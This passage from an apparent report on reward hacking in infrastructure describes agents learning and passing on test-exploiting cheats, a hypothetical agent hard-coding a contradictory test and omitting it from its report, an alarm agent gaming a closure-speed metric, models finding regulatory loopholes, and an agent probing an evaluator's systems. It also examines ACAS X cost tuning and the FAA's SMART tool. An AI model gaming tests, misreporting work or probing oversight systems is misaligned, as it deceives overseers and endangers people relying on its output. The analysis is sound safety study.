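Cheating can also pass from one agent to another. Hu and colleagues trained small models on programming problems after exposing them to documents about weaknesses in the testing software. The models learned to exploit these weaknesses, and the researchers then gave the models' passing programs to other agents as examples for different problems. After seeing ten examples from one small model, Claude Opus 4.7 used the cheat in 84.9% of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When agents passed programs along a chain on hard problems, the cheating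 often continued after the original model had left, and in some chains it increased.

Engineers often get reliability from duplicate systems that are unlikely to fail at the same time. Two agents that work from the same code may fail together, so having one check the other adds less protection than it seems. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of cheating programs that got through, but separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions.

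### From a gamed test to a power line

Suppose a grid operator asks an agent to rewrite the program that calculates how much current a power line can carry in given weather. The specification gives 900 amps at 35°C. One of the tests, left over from a thicker cable, expects 1,000. An agent that behaves as GPT-5.6 usually did in Ozer and Nti's experiment adds a special case that returns 1,000 amps at 35°C, and all the tests pass. Its report does not mention that the test contradicts the specification. The reviewer, who has dozens of changes to check, sees the passing tests and approves the program.

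The program then works correctly on most days. On a hot afternoon it overstates the line's limit by 11%, just as air conditioners push up demand and the heat makes the line sag. The control room's displays show more spare capacity than the line has, and the software that checks the N-1 criterion uses the wrong limit too. The agent has never sent a command to the grid, but people and equipment authorized to do so now rely on its work.

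Several checks could break this chain. A reviewer might notice the odd exception, or engineers might compare the new program with the old one over a full range of temperatures. Tests that the agent can't see or alter are especially useful. Hu and colleagues identified cheating by running each program again outside the ordinary testing software, where the tricks had no effect. Ozer and Nti's added sentence would also help if the specification is right. But much of what air traffic controllers want is not in any specification, as Kent and colleagues found with natural-looking manoeuvres, so the tests may be the agent's only definition of it.

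An agent that helps develop other controllers could do harm less directly. If an engineer asked it to raise the success rate of a program that resolves conflicts between aircraft, it could change what counts as a success. Li and colleagues wrote their definition of success in good faith, and it still included flights that had lost separation.

### An assistant judged on closing alarms

Control rooms and maintenance teams handle long lists of alarms and repair tickets, and it is easy to measure how quickly they close them. Suppose an operator lets an agent sort 1,000 equipment alarms a week and judges it by the share it closes within ten minutes. Ten of the alarms point to a real fault, and the other 990 are duplicates or brief sensor errors. Investigating an alarm properly takes half an hour.

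An agent that closes every alarm as a duplicate gets a perfect score for speed, and 99% of its decisions are correct. A supervisor who checks a random 50 closures each week has about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. The screen also shows fewer alarms, so staff have less reason to look for trouble, and they don't notice any warning before a transformer that has been overheating for days fails.

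The agent does not have to be trained on closing times for this to happen. The operator might state the target in its instructions, or try several agents and keep the one with the fastest closures. Selecting the fastest agent rewards careless closing even if none of the agents was given the target. A better measure would count faults that staff later traced to a closed alarm, but such faults are rare and may take months to appear. The supervisor could also check closures from the most critical equipment first, instead of at random.

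The example is invented, but the agent that deleted another team's file made a similar error. It met a target for storage space at the expense of people the target did not cover. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which an automatic classifier labelled 622 as destructive actions and 87 as faked metrics. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without problems, so they show the kinds of failure that users describe but not how common each is.

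### Loopholes in regulations

Regulations also set measurable conditions that stand for a broader purpose, but they are slower to change than tests or closing times, which an operator can change in a day. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, investigated whether models would learn to exploit gaps between the conditions and the purpose. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated sets of rules in areas such as finance, health care and immigration. They based 32 on real regulations, leaving out the amendments that had later closed loopholes, and invented the other 40.

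The model read the rules and the scoring system, then wrote a plan in ordinary language. A second model translated the plan into actions from a hidden list and calculated the outcome. Plans that broke a rule received no reward, and valid plans received a larger reward if they beat the best score so far. After each round, the researchers' software added a rule against every loophole the model had used. The model was never instructed to find loopholes, but rewarding it for beating the previous best after each rule change favours finding new ones.

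On the real regulations, the trained model's plans matched 61% of the missing amendments, and 91% of its plans matched at least one. For airline ticket rules, a single plan exploited gaps that nine of the ten later amendments addressed. Training accounted for only part of this ability. The same number of plans sampled from the untrained model matched 54% of the amendments, and on the invented rules, at least one method without training did as well as training or better. The model may also have read about the real loopholes, which were public. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a model trained only on the real regulations found more loopholes in the invented rules than models trained on those rules.

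When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. This is probably because a plan that obeys the wording of a rule never incurs the penalty for breaking it. New rules often had the same weakness, and some later plans adapted the old method to the new wording. The safeguards built into models also missed most cases. Models often refused when asked directly for loopholes but almost never when asked to maximise a score, and the trained model identified only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative.

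The simulated institutions are much simpler than real ones, and Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not an estimate of real damage. But infrastructure rules have the same structure. Suppose a rule requires a utility to repair any defect within 30 days of an inspector recording it. An agent asked to plan inspections at the lowest cost without missing a deadline could postpone visits to the oldest lines until repair crews were free. The utility would then meet every deadline even though defects on those lines went unrepaired for longer. Liu and colleagues suggest using their method to find such gaps before a rule takes effect, with experts checking the results.

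### Whether keeping agents out of real-time control is enough

One objection, which has considerable merit, is that none of this matters much as long as language-model agents have no direct control over aircraft or power lines. On the power grid, governors and protective relays have to respond faster than an agent can write out its reasoning, and in aviation human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated. An agent without access to controls cannot turn one aircraft towards another, even if doing so would raise its score.

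But neither the power line example nor the alarm example requires that access. In both, the agent affects the grid through information that people and other programs trust. A rule that only bans agents from sending commands would allow both.

The ban also has to withstand an agent that tries to get round it. OpenAI's isolation failed in July 2026. AISI's security worked when one of its tests accidentally included an impossible task and the agent tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure design. An agent on a utility's network would also start with permissions that an intruder would have to steal.

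Separation from real-time control gives people time to check an agent's work. A change to control software may go through weeks of testing before anyone installs it, which gives engineers a chance to find a faulty exception. But an alarm that an agent has closed may need attention within minutes, and by then nobody is looking at it. If an operator lets the agent sort alarms but leaves people to close them, people can still catch the agent's mistakes, though the agent saves less time.

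## The optimised collision-avoidance system ACAS X

ACAS X, the successor to the onboard collision avoidance system TCAS II, can only tell pilots how fast to climb or descend, and engineers can look up its advice for any situation in its model. A language-model agent, by contrast, can take so many actions that nobody could list its possible shortcuts in advance. ACAS X is the best-documented case of aviation accepting a policy derived by computer optimisation. Its developers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published the costs they used in a research version, some of the bad advice that early versions gave, and the changes they made. They don't call any of these faults reward hacking, but several fit the definition.

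### The hand-written rules of TCAS

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how TCAS selects its advice to pilots. The system extends the current paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If this puts the aircraft close together soon, it calculates the effect of a climb and of a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. It selects the direction that gives more separation, then the lowest vertical speed that gives enough.

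Aircraft rarely fly exactly as predicted, so engineers spent decades adding special rules for sensor errors, slow pilots and intruders that change course. These rules interact, which makes them hard to revise. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest version of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

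ACAS X weighs the possible paths of aircraft by their probability. A straight-line prediction considers only the most likely path, and a system that prepared for the worst possible path would alert far too often. The designers of ACAS X specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the advice.

### Computing a table of advice

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) begins with two aircraft flying towards each other. Five quantities describe the situation: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds left until they pass, and the current advice, including how soon the pilot will act on it. The researchers divided these into steps, such as 100 feet or one second, which gave 8.7 million possible situations.

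They then specified how a situation can change from one second to the next. When a pilot is not following an instruction, the aircraft's vertical speed changes at random, usually by a little. A pilot begins to follow a first instruction 5 seconds after receiving it. The model therefore gives a probability for each situation that could follow a given instruction.

The designers also assigned a cost to each event they wanted to avoid.

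| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversing the advice from climb to descend, or the opposite | 0.01 |
| Strengthening the advice | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision means two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The penalties treat 100 alerts as being as bad as one near mid-air collision. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose these penalties "somewhat arbitrarily" for a research prototype, so the finished system does not use the same values.

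The optimisation method, dynamic programming, starts at the moment the aircraft pass and works backwards. At that moment a situation costs 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 if they are not. For each situation one second earlier, the program considers every permitted instruction. It averages the costs of the situations that could follow, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the cost of the instruction itself. The lowest total becomes the cost of that earlier situation:

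J_k(s) = min_a [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_(k−1)(s′) ]

Here J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost of situation s with k seconds left, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of instruction a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to situation s′. The sum covers every possible s′. The program repeats this step, working backwards in time, until it reaches 40 seconds before the aircraft pass. The calculation took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table.

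In flight, the equipment estimates the situation once a second, looks up the expected cost of each option and chooses the one with the lowest cost. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.012 for descending, 0.013 for giving no instruction and 0.020 for climbing, so the equipment instructed the pilot to descend.

### What happens when one cost changes

Suppose an alert would cut the chance of a near collision from 2% to 0.5%, and this is the last second at which it could help. If the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert, the expected penalty is 0.015 with the alert and 0.02 without it, so the system alerts. If the designers raise the alert penalty to 0.1, the expected penalty with the alert rises to 0.105, and the system does not alert.

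Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos measured this effect using a model of US air traffic built from nine months of radar records. The "robust" versions in the table plan for the worst of three assumptions about how erratically aircraft move.

| Logic | Cost of an alert | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Not applicable | 113 | 92.9% |
| Optimised | 0.01 | 8.8 | 93.2% |
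| Optimised, robust | 0.01 | 3.0 | 96.3% |
| Optimised, robust | 0.10 | 29 | 83.1% |

Raising the penalty for alerts tenfold removed about one alert in seven and led to ten times as many near collisions. The alert rates show that these encounters were far more dangerous than ordinary flights, so the comparison between rows matters more than the figures themselves.

The smallest number in the list of costs, a reward for each second of silence, also had a large effect. The designers included it to encourage the system to end an alert once the danger had passed. Like the points in CoastRunners, it gave partial credit for something that usually goes with success. In a later test with two intruders, the researchers had lowered the alert cost to 0.001, so ten seconds of silence earned as much as avoiding one alert. When they removed the reward, near collisions fell from 11.4 to 8.5 per 10,000 encounters,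 while the share of encounters with an alert rose only from 60.7% to 62.2%. The share in which the system had to strengthen its advice fell from 14% to 5%. The reward had probably been causing the system to end some alerts too early.

### Advice that was optimal but unacceptable

Holland and colleagues report that the developers revised the costs nine times over fifteen months. They tested each version on millions of simulated encounters and on more than 100,000 real ones that radar had recorded around busy US airports. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure, including several not in the cost function.

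The first of these versions reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. A real crew would have heard a rapid series of contradictory commands. The penalties published for the prototype suggest how an optimiser could arrive at such advice. Ten reversals at 0.01 each add up to 0.1, compared with 1 for a near collision, so the optimiser would accept them if they lowered the chance of a near collision by more than 10 percentage points. The simulated pilot never becomes confused or stops trusting the equipment, so the calculation leaves out the main reason to avoid reversals.

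The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter, which turned the penalty into a hard constraint. They also examined many of the remaining reversals by hand and accepted one only if the intruder had changed course after the first alert, since otherwise the system should have given better advice at the start. The final version reversed its advice about two thirds less often than TCAS.

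Another fault did not show in the total number of alerts. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS overall, but they issued more orders to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight the most. An order to level off causes little trouble if the pilot was about to do so anyway, but the optimisation penalised every alert equally, so it did not favour the milder ones. The developers added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. By the ninth version, disruptive alerts were 28% less frequent than with TCAS.

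The cost function also did not adequately specify when aircraft should cross each other's altitude. Pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them, even when that is the safest option. The first version advised such crossings 54% more often than TCAS, and the last version advised them 53% less often.

The designers left approaches to parallel runways out of the model because this procedure, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose, is safe unless somebody makes a mistake. In tests that Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012, ACAS X issued 10,363 alerts during these approaches and TCAS issued 7,580. Too many alerts can reduce safety by leading operators to switch off the instructions, as some already did with TCAS during parallel approaches. The developers added a separate table that pilots can apply to one chosen aircraft, while the general table continues to protect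 against all others.

People had to recognise most of these faults. Holland and colleagues examined hundreds of encounters one by one and used a cockpit simulator to judge the timing of alerts. They also plotted the table's advice for each altitude and time. Once they had identified a type of bad advice, they could write a test for it and search all the recorded encounters. The FAA then scheduled a flight test for August 2013 with twelve types of encounter, including parallel approaches and encounters with several aircraft.

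### Advice that depended on errors in the model

Maps of the research version showed that it never issued a first alert in the last 5 seconds before the aircraft passed. The simulated pilot always took 5 seconds to react, so a later alert would have been penalised without any benefit. Real pilots sometimes react faster, so Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos tried a model in which the pilot has a one in six chance of responding each second, which makes some late alerts worthwhile.

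The maps also showed the system waiting to give advice when an intruder was at almost the same altitude, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. Waiting turned out to be sensible, because after a short delay it is often clear which aircraft will end up higher, and the system avoids giving advice that it would later have to reverse.

A more serious error appeared when both aircraft carried the new system. One version optimised their manoeuvres jointly and assumed that both had the same accurate information about the encounter. With perfect sensors, it had 7.7 near collisions per million simulated encounters, compared with 12 for TCAS. With realistic sensor errors, it had 165, compared with about 14 for TCAS. Sometimes both aircraft calculated that they were the higher one, or both calculated that they were the lower one, so they moved in the same direction.

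A policy that beat TCAS in the idealised model was twelve times worse under realistic conditions, which is the simulator exploitation described earlier. A less ambitious design did much better, with 6.8 near collisions per million encounters under the same sensor errors. In this design, each aircraft used a table that assumed no cooperation from the other, and a simple rule forced one of them to choose a compatible direction.

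### The improvement over TCAS

Holland and colleagues estimated that near collisions would occur 1.48% as often with the ninth version of ACAS X as with no system at all. The figure for TCAS was 3.60%, so the risk with ACAS X was 59% lower than with TCAS. Both figures include near collisions that the advice itself causes, and ACAS X halved these. It also reduced alerts, though the paper gives conflicting figures of 50% and 59%. It strengthened its advice 6% more often than TCAS, because it tends to start with a mild instruction and strengthen it if necessary.

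The improvement is smaller than the first simulations suggested. In a million head-on encounters drawn from the model used for the optimisation, the 2011 prototype had three near collisions and TCAS had 169. The two systems and the measures differ, so the results are not directly comparable. However, a test based on the same assumptions as the optimisation usually overstates the optimised system's performance.

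The reduction in alerts may also be overstated. The recorded encounters were ones in which TCAS had alerted, so they could show which of those alerts ACAS X would remove but not which new ones it would add. Separate simulations of particular procedures covered part of this gap. The developers had also used the same records to tune the costs. The safety estimate has a different weakness, since it depends on a standard model of how pilots respond.

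Settling the question from service experience would take a very long time. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport aircraft at about one in 100 million flight hours. Even a system that doubled this rate might operate for years before anyone could distinguish the increase from chance.

### What the formal proofs assume

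A formal proof covers every encounter that meets its assumptions, whereas simulations cover only a sample of possible encounters. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the main safety theorem for ACAS X. Advice counts as safe if the pilot could follow it indefinitely without needing another instruction. If an encounter starts with safe advice and every new instruction is also safe, the aircraft will not collide, however long the encounter lasts.

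The theorem assumes that the pilot reacts within a certain time and follows the instruction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) points out that the earlier proofs also assumed that the intruder flies at constant horizontal and vertical speed. It therefore treats the encounter as a game between two aircraft, in which the intruder can make its own decisions.

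The theorem concerns a test for safe advice, not the ACAS X table itself. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) compared the two in *Formal Verification of ACAS X* and found situations in which the table's advice failed the test. Such a counterexample does not always mean that the aircraft would collide, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice later, while this version of the test requires one instruction to be enough. The optimiser also minimises an average penalty, so it will leave a small chance of a near collision if removing it would require many extra alerts. Developers can still use the counterexamples to identify exactly which advice to examine, which they cannot do from a low average rate of near collisions.

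### Searching for likely failures

Near collisions are so rare that random simulation wastes most of its computing time on safe encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search that used reinforcement learning to find failures in prototypes of ACAS X. The learning program controlled the chance events in the simulator. It earned a reward for causing a near collision, and a larger one if the events leading to it were more probable, which directed the search towards failures that could plausibly happen. A second version ran two systems through the same events and looked for cases in which only one failed, so engineers could find encounters that TCAS handled better than ACAS X.

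The search is itself an optimiser with a proxy reward, and it can exploit errors in the simulator. Such exploits do less harm here than in a controller, because engineers review each failure before they act on it. The larger limitation is that failures may exist even when the search finds none. The ranking of failures also depends on the simulator's probabilities, which may be wrong for unusual pilots or procedures.

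### Neural networks for the drone version

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can also advise turns. It uses more quantities to describe each situation, and its tables take up several gigabytes. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate a research version of the table in a few megabytes. The networks are small enough for simple onboard computers, but engineers can no longer look up the advice for each situation in a table. A network might also give bad advice in situations that fall between the points it was trained on.

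Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a program called Reluplex to check such networks. Each of the 45 networks contained 300 simple units that output either zero or their input. There are far too many combinations of these two states to check one by one, so Reluplex mostly postpones the choice and considers a unit's two states separately only when it has to. It proved that the networks tested never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is nearby, straight ahead and approaching. For other properties, it sometimes ran out of time or found a counterexample.

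Such a proof covers every input in the specified range, which no number of test flights could do. But it concerns a single decision by the network, so it does not show that a drone following the advice for a minute will avoid a collision. It also does not show that the researchers chose the right properties to check. A network could satisfy all of them and still reproduce a bad trade-off in the original costs.

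### Adoption and the Washington collision

RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018 as the successor to TCAS, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing*. A standard specifies what manufacturers should build but does not require airlines to buy the equipment. In 2026 US rules still required TCAS on airliners, and Congress was considering whether to change them.

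The question became more urgent after 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB, the US accident investigator, attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management. It also asked RTCA to finish a standard for ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, and the FAA to require ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports once the standard is published.

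The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a bill that would set up a committee to recommend how to require ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, wherever the rules now require TCAS. NTSB staff worried that the bill's detailed requirements for new alerts might hamper the introduction of ACAS Xa. They also noted that one provision did not apply to military aircraft, although one of the two aircraft in the collision was military.

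In late July 2026 the House and Senate still had competing bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In September the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of its 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The optimised logic has therefore passed technical review well before any general requirement to use it.

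### Why the method worked for ACAS X

The developers could find and fix bad advice largely because the problem was small. Dynamic programming computed the best policy for their simplified model almost exactly, so strange advice usually meant that a penalty or an assumption was wrong. When the air traffic programs that Li and colleagues trained allowed near collisions, engineers could not tell whether the reward or incomplete learning caused them.

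Engineers can also check a small table completely. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos calculated the probability of a near collision from all 8.7 million situations in eight seconds. Ordinary simulation would have taken 17 years at one minute per situation. The table does not change in flight, so aircraft carry the same logic that engineers review.

This advantage disappears quickly as aircraft are added, because each further intruder would make the table at least 100 times larger. The 263-megabyte table would grow to about 26 gigabytes with two intruders and 2.6 terabytes with three. The developers avoided this by consulting the two-aircraft table separately for each intruder and combining the answers. Adding the costs together created a new proxy error, because it counted the penalty for one alert twice and made the system alert too late. This method led to 15.4 near collisions per 10,000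 encounters, compared with 11.4 when the developers judged each instruction by its highest cost against any single intruder.

A program that controlled a whole sector would have to consider the routes, speeds and headings of a dozen or more aircraft. Its policy would not fit in a complete table, so its designers would have to use a neural network or a search during operation. Reluplex checked networks with 300 units, which are tiny by modern standards. The program would also have a much broader task than ACAS X, which acts only in the last minute before a possible collision and has a short list of instructions.

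The developers of ACAS X could also compare it with TCAS, an older system with a long safety record. They could simulate a million encounters in about ten minutes and find where the new system's advice was worse. An automated sector controller would have to match human controllers instead, and its developers couldn't put a team of people through a million encounters each time they changed the reward.

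## SMART, the US traffic-planning tool launched in 2026

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) forecasts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends new routes and departure times. It is used in flow management, hours or more ahead, whereas ACAS X acts in the last minute before a possible collision. SMART went from contract to national use in under five months. The developers of ACAS X published years of tests, but much less is public about how SMART produces its recommendations.

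The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* explains that airlines and the FAA often plan with different data and on different timelines, so conflicts between their plans may not emerge until aircraft are at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. SMART is meant to solve this by giving everyone the same forecast and updating it during the day. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reports that the forecast combines 200 sources of data, which cover staffing levels for controllers and the weather as well as the amount of traffic and the routes it takes.

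### From contract to national use

In May 2026, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford hoped for a "soft test" in September and expected the system to be operational by the end of the year, according to CAPA's *FAA hoping to test SMART system in Sep-2026* (2026). On 16 June, an FAA adviser described the first stage as a "bounded introduction" that would cover only traffic at 24,000 feet and above. CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reported that the agency still had to define key functions.

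Six days later the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence, a startup, over the much larger Palantir and Thales. FLYING Magazine's *Get SMART* (2026) puts the contract's reported value at $875 million over 12 years. The FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026) explains that the contract also covers new core software for the national command centre, and that SMART is an enhancement within that software.

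SMART began limited operations on 21 September, 91 days after the award, with flights at the three main airports around Washington. Air Space Intelligence had already been working on it with the FAA, so development took longer than three months. By comparison, ACAS X's developers spent fifteen months revising its cost function alone. A planning tool still needs some proof that it works, but less than ACAS X does, because people have hours to reject its advice.

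On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which control flights between airports across the country. Members of Congress had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before national use, but the announcement came on day 50. The FAA may have cut the evaluation short, or it may be continuing it alongside national use. If Bedford's end-of-year target meant national use, waiting for the evaluation to end on 20 December would have left only 11 days to meet it.

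The other 40 days would probably have been more informative. Late September to early November falls between the summer thunderstorms and the winter snow, and before the Thanksgiving rush. In the earlier example of an airport that could land only 90 of its 100 scheduled flights, the fault in the delay measure appeared only when capacity ran short. The FAA can still collect data on such days, but every centre now uses SMART, so there is no centre without the tool for comparison.

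### How a recommendation reaches a pilot

When SMART forecasts in the morning that storms will overload a sector in the early afternoon, specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the forecast and send a recommendation to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes it to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on it. If they do, air traffic control gives pilots the new route or departure time in much the usual way.

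Three groups can therefore stop a bad recommendation, but each is best placed to catch a different mistake. A local manager can probably tell when a reroute would overload one of the facility's sectors, but has little reason to reject a plan that helps the facility and delays flights two states away. Although the command centre has the national view to notice those delays, it knows less about how busy a sector feels to its controllers. How well the specialists in Washington can judge a recommendation depends on whether they see the flights that would lose time as well as the expected savings.

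### Support and objections

The FAA argues that earlier warning gives planners more options. If they find a conflict between plans the night before, a small change to a departure time may be enough to resolve it, whereas a conflict that appears in flight may require a long detour. The agency expects less delay, lower fuel use and faster recovery from bad weather. It also stresses that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

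The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, welcomed the idea at first. *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports that its president, Nick Daniels, said in April that "humans will separate airplanes" and that controllers had lacked a system to help manage national traffic before the day begins. By November the union was complaining that it had played no part in designing or testing SMART, according to America 2.0's news tracker *FAA Outage* (2026), which cites the technology site Ars Technica. This complaint about how the FAA built the tool is compatible with the union's earlier support for its purpose.

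Airlines had more practical worries. Days before the launch, they still could not get answers to basic questions, including whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico. LampLighter's *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool* (2026) reposts a passage from the same report saying that the confusion eased in the final week, after officials explained that they would begin more modestly. Airlines have good reason to want a choice, because a new departure time that saves one aircraft ten minutes may cause 30 of its passengers to miss a connection, or push a crew past its legal working hours.

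On launch day, Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, called for the FAA to suspend SMART until the agency had established that the tool was safe. Less than two weeks later, he said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). Other critics doubted SMART's value more than its safety, saying it will not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

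The most detailed objections came in a letter to the FAA and the Department of Transportation on 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). More than two dozen lawmakers asked for a pause until they understood how the FAA had tested SMART and how it would evaluate the tool. They had seen no safety evaluation, and several sources had told them that front-line staff learned of the launch only days before or not at all. They also worried that overworked staff would rely too heavily on automated advice, a tendency known as automation bias.

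Many of their questions concerned testing. They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment, whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and how SMART performed in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked whether the department had classed SMART as high-impact AI under White House memorandum M-25-21, a classification that would require testing before use.

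Other questions bear more directly on reward hacking. The lawmakers asked how much weight staff should give a recommendation, and whether they could override it after local managers had accepted it. They also asked whether the FAA records which recommendations staff accept or override, what data the 90-day evaluation would collect, and who would judge its success and by which metrics. If an agency chooses its metrics after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that improved.

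### What the FAA has answered

The lawmakers asked for answers by 19 October. The FAA does not appear to have published a reply, and its 10 November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). Lawmakers then objected to the national extension too, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

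SMART's recommendations pass through Washington, Warrenton and the local facilities, and managers may decline them. This process does not show whether a controller can reverse a recommendation that a manager has accepted. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has said that SMART is not connected to the systems that process radar data for controllers, which partly explains how it fits in with existing equipment. The savings figures in the November announcement give some idea of what the FAA is measuring, but not of what result it would have treated as a failure.

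The most important missing information for judging SMART's risk of reward hacking is its objective. The FAA refers to the "most efficient" routes without defining efficiency, and it has published no formula or list of weights. It is also unclear whether SMART searches for the plan with the best score or mainly forecasts congestion and leaves people to decide how to respond. If it searches, its proxy could be anything from the minutes saved by rerouted flights to total delay across the country with a penalty for crowded sectors. The second would be much harder to exploit.

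### What the savings figures measure

SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area between 21 September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, according to FAA figures in *FAA’s SMART AI System Now Active at All 22 ARTCCs* (Daleo, 2026). The total savings were 30 hours and a little under 14,400 gallons.

That is between three and four flights a day. If the three airports together handle about 2,000 flights a day, SMART changed the route of roughly one in 550. So few changes could hardly have caused much congestion, which makes the trial weak evidence about a national system that may one day reroute hundreds of flights at once. The trial was also too small to detect a rare hazard. Even if none of the 180 flights had a safety incident, the true incident rate could be as high as about one in 60.

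Nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route, so the saving has to be an estimate. The FAA has not explained how it made its estimate. If it used the same forecast that prompted the reroute, the estimate is probably too high, because planners tend to move the flights with the worst forecasts, and many of those forecasts are too pessimistic.

This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and its effect can be large. Suppose that, across all possible reroutes, the true savings and the forecast errors are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. A reroute predicted to save 10 minutes will save 5 on average. The FAA could check for this effect by comparing its forecasts with the actual times of similar flights that kept their original routes.

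Some flights may also have lost time, which the average wouldn't show. If 150 flights saved 14 minutes each and the other 30 lost 10, the average would still be 10 minutes saved. The figures also don't separate time in the air from time on the ground. The time and fuel figures together imply a saving of about 8 gallons a minute, or 480 an hour, but a Boeing 737 burns roughly 800 gallons an hour in cruise. Either many of the flights were smaller jets, or some of the saved minutes were on the ground, where aircraft use much less fuel. Publishing the results flight by flight would show whether any flights lost time and how much of the saved time was in the air.

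### What the savings figures leave out

An average over only the rerouted flights leaves out any effect on other flights. Suppose planners move three flights to a quieter route and each saves 10 minutes, but the extra traffic there delays 20 other flights by 2 minutes each. The 23 flights lose a total of 10 minutes, but the reported result is still a saving of 10 minutes per rerouted flight. The average can also understate SMART's benefit, because when three flights leave a queue, the flights behind them move up, and the published figures don't include the time those flights save.

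To find out which effect is larger, analysts would need the delay of every flight planned through the affected sectors, including those held on the ground or cancelled. Records of other restrictions would also help. The FAA's Air Traffic Control System Command Center lists ground delay programs, which hold departures bound for a congested airport, and miles-in-trail restrictions, which set a minimum gap between successive aircraft on a route. If these restrictions became more common on neighbouring routes after SMART moved traffic there, the delay probably moved there too.

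The minutes saved by a reroute also don't reflect controllers' workload. An unusual path may need extra radio calls and more coordination between sectors. Measuring this would require minute-by-minute counts of aircraft in each sector, the number of instructions per flight, and controllers' own reports of being overloaded, all compared with similar days without the reroutes. SMART's staffing information could ease or add to the workload, since planners could use it to keep traffic away from short-staffed sectors or to fill every fully staffed one to its limit.

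The FAA lists "maximizing existing airspace capacity" among the tool's benefits, but this could use up the spare capacity needed to handle disruptions. Suppose a sector can safely take 15 aircraft at a time. One plan peaks at 12 aircraft, and another peaks at 15 but saves each flight an extra minute. On a calm day the second plan is better on both published measures. If a storm then closes part of the next sector and four aircraft have to come through this one, the first plan has room for three and the second has room for none. Evidence of lost spare capacity would include sectors coming close to their limits more often, and more airborne holding, more diversions and longer recoveries after a storm or an outage.

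The FAA's stated goal of "zero delays at the start of the day" could create another weakness, because SMART helps airlines and the agency agree on departure times in advance. If planners move an 8:00 departure to 8:20 the evening before and it leaves at 8:20, it is on time by the new schedule but 20 minutes late by the old one. A program scored against the new schedule could reduce recorded delay to zero by changing enough departure times. Reporting delay against the departure times in effect when airlines first sold the tickets would prevent this.

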